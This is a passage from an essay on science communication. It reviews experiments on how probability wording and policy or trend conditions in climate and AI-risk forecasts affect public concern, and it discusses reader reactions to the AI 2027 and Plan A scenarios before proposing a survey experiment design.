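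These results don't rule out a modest effect. In the first experiment, about 330 people rated each policy under each scenario, which gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two scenarios. Rodon and colleagues add that their scenarios were abstract and that the year 2100 may feel too distant to be urgent.

The experiments also varied the severity of the warning but not its conditions. Alongside the graph, participants read that, according to some experts, temperatures "could increase" by a certain amount, but not what governments would do in the meantime. Those who saw the 4°C version weren't told whether the warming would result from inaction or happen despite new policies. These two readings might lead to quite different views about paying more tax.

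### The word for a small chance

AI forecasters often put the probability of catastrophe well below 50%, and how they word it could affect whether readers take the forecast seriously. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants understood the phrases to mean roughly the same number, usually between 15% and 25%.

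In one experiment, 802 British adults each read a single statement from the IPCC about the chance of 3°C of warming. They estimated how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with it and rated their own concern:

| Statement | Scientists expected to agree | Average concern |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 2.66 |
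| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 2.70 |

The positive phrase and the numerical range made the projection seem much more widely accepted, but concern didn't differ significantly between the four statements. In another experiment, with newspaper headlines, "a small possibility" made a projection of rising temperatures seem better supported by evidence than "unlikely" did, by 0.77 standard deviations. The same change in wording made no significant difference for a projection about rainfall. A later experiment with 873 people found more concern after the positive wording, so the effect on concern is less consistent than the effect on perceived agreement.

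One reason, Juanchich and colleagues suggest, is that people commonly say "unlikely" to contradict someone or to describe outcomes so extreme that no evidence supports them. A forecaster who writes that an AI disaster is "unlikely unless safeguards weaken" may therefore seem to be dismissing the danger. Writing "a 5% chance, or 15% if safeguards weaken" avoids this problem and gives more information, though nobody seems to have tested either wording on readers.

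### A trial that adds growth to climate warnings

A large American trial may provide better evidence on trends. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a plan to survey 10,000 people. One group reads about the projected impacts of climate change, and another reads about the same impacts together with projections of economic and population growth. Each has its own control group.

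The researchers predict that both treatments will raise support for moderate measures, such as product labels and modest carbon taxes. They expect the information about growth to reduce support for drastic ones, such as bans on fossil fuels. If these predictions are correct, readers' policy views depend partly on their assumptions about the rest of the future, which a warning alone does not describe. The trial is due to end in January 2027, and its registry entry gives no results.

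### Stories about life under a policy

A short text about a distant disaster may be too weak to change anyone's mind about policy. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more personal method, in which Americans spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with an AI system that suggested the next few words. The story was about either a 14-month wait for a specialist medical appointment, caused by government cuts to grants for training specialists, or a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same issue, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

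The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

| Issue and sample | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security (894 people) | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed support for policy far more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. The two studies also asked different questions about policy, which may explain part of the difference. In the science study, people who knew little about the subject changed their views somewhat, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. The same might happen with AI, where many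 readers have a firm view of the technology but few have one about, say, data centre inspections.

The story about the specialist's waiting list comes close to a policy-conditional warning, since the grant cuts cause the delay. But the experiment had no matching story in which the grants stayed in place, so it shows the effect of adding a vivid story without isolating the effect of the policy condition.

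### How the public read *AI 2027* and Plan A

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are much longer stories, and thousands of people have argued about them online. Their reactions are weak evidence about readers in general, because they chose to read the scenarios and comment on them, and many of them work on AI or write about it. The largest collection of responses to Plan A, in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also reflects the choices of a writer who thinks the plan deserves serious consideration.

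Some readers treated a scenario as a prediction. One forum commenter took *AI 2027* to predict a strong chance that everyone would effectively be dead within six years, although the story gives no probability for either of its endings. Mowshowitz describes the race ending as the default its writers expect, and the slowdown ending as a desperate last attempt that they arranged to have succeed. He may be right about their opinions, but a reader who follows him will treat the race ending as a forecast and the slowdown ending as an exception, when both are conditional.

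Plan A caused the opposite confusion, because it is a recommendation that contains predictions. Richard Ngo, who had commented on drafts, called it an optimistic forecast and complained that it was hard to tell the goals from the details included for realism. Mowshowitz says many people struggled with this. Thomas Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two, but most readers evidently didn't look there.

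Summaries left out much of the proposal. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios journalist who reduced it to "slow everything down". The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok described it as a plan to pause while people work out what to do. Larsen asked whether Tabarrok had read the proposal, since it recommends advancing quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and only then stopping for a while.

Mowshowitz expected "ASI by 2040" (artificial superintelligence) to be one of the few points people would remember. Someone who forgets that this date depends on Plan A will think the forecasters expect superintelligence ten years later than they do. Ngo suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz answered that critics would then complain about a scenario with no dates, which seems likely.

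Many readers judged the policy implausible. Some were sure America would never accept the deal, and others were sure China wouldn't. Kyle Corbitt, a technologist, found the technical story roughly plausible but the politics naive, and doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres. The journalist Timothy B. Lee also found the scenario implausible, but because he doesn't share the view that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. A more realistic treaty might persuade Corbitt but would not persuade Lee, who rejects the scenario's assumptions about AI.

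A reader can also mistake an unlikely condition for a bad conditional forecast, confusing a plan's chance of being adopted with its chance of working. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, did this at first. He thought the plan was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. On reflection, he decided that the problem was simply hard and that this was the best plan available.

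Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed a way for sceptics and people worried about AI to agree without settling how fast it will advance. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, and agree to consider a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them appeared by a certain date. Both sides could accept this because each expects to be right about whether the signs will appear. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have quickly passed earlier red lines almost without noticing.

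### An experiment on the condition itself

These reactions raise questions that a survey experiment could answer at moderate cost. The simplest version would cross a trend clause with a policy clause and attach the same probability to every sentence:

| | No policy clause | Policy clause |
|---|---|---|
| No trend clause | The chance that attackers will use AI to black out a large country for a week before 2032 is 12%. | If safeguards stay as they are, the chance is 12%. |
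| Trend clause | If AI capability keeps growing at its present rate, the chance is 12%. | If AI capability keeps growing at its present rate and safeguards stay as they are, the chance is 12%. |

Each participant would read one sentence, with the event spelled out in full, inside an otherwise identical short news article. A fifth group would read an unrelated article, to show whether the forecast had any effect. Neither clause names an agent, because naming one can by itself change how much blame readers assign, as in the candle experiments.

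To isolate the effect of a single assumption, a study has to keep everything else in the readings identical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four readings, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid essay about the near future, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. That is a reasonable way to test whether experts respond differently to different arguments, but the readings also differ in author, style and subject, so it can't show how much any one assumption matters.

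A single forecaster could honestly give 12% in all four sentences only if neither condition affected the risk, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the forecast was invented. The four sentences also give readers different information. A 12% risk if safeguards stay as they are implies a lower overall risk than a plain 12%, provided that someone might add safeguards and that they would work. People who worry less after reading the policy clause may therefore have understood it correctly. To check this, researchers could ask participants to estimate the overall risk and the chance that the condition will hold.

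Participants would first rate their worry and, separately, their support for policies with stated costs. These policies should include backup power for hospitals, compulsory security tests for AI models and a limit on the largest training runs. If the trend clause increases support for the limit and the policy clause increases support for the tests, the condition would be influencing which intervention people prefer. Offering participants a real petition to sign would show whether any of them act on their answers.

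Participants would then rate how much governments, AI companies and people like themselves could do to change the risk, which would test whether a trend clause makes disaster feel inevitable. Questions about blame should come afterwards, because imagining that the blackout has happened could itself raise worry. Participants would divide responsibility among the attackers, AI developers, chip suppliers, grid operators and governments.

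A week later, the researchers would ask participants to say what the article had predicted, first in their own words and then by choosing from the four sentences. They would count how many people remembered the 12%, how many the condition, and how many only the number. Finally, they would describe a future in which governments added safeguards and no blackout occurred, and ask whether the forecaster had been wrong. Participants who read the policy clause should say the forecast no longer applied. If most of them call it a false alarm, stating the condition once doesn't protect a forecaster's reputation.

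*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) uses a similar design. It registered a survey of 1,500 people that independently varies three things, including which educational video participants watch and whether the questions open with a reminder of advances in AI. It also checks whether participants understood the video. An experiment on conditions would need more people because its treatment is only a few words long. With 1,000 people in each of four groups, it could compare 2,000 people who read a policy clause with 2,000 who didn't. By Bilén and colleagues' calculation, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.4 percentage points. The same sample could reliably detect whether the two clauses together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects only if the gap were about 9 points or more.

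Recruitment would be affordable. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgets $13,175 for about 1,600 participants in the United States and Britain. At that rate, 5,000 people would cost about $41,000, or roughly half that if the budget covers 1,600 people in each country. The follow-up a week later would cost extra. Some participants wouldn't return for it, so the researchers should check whether dropout rates were similar across the groups.
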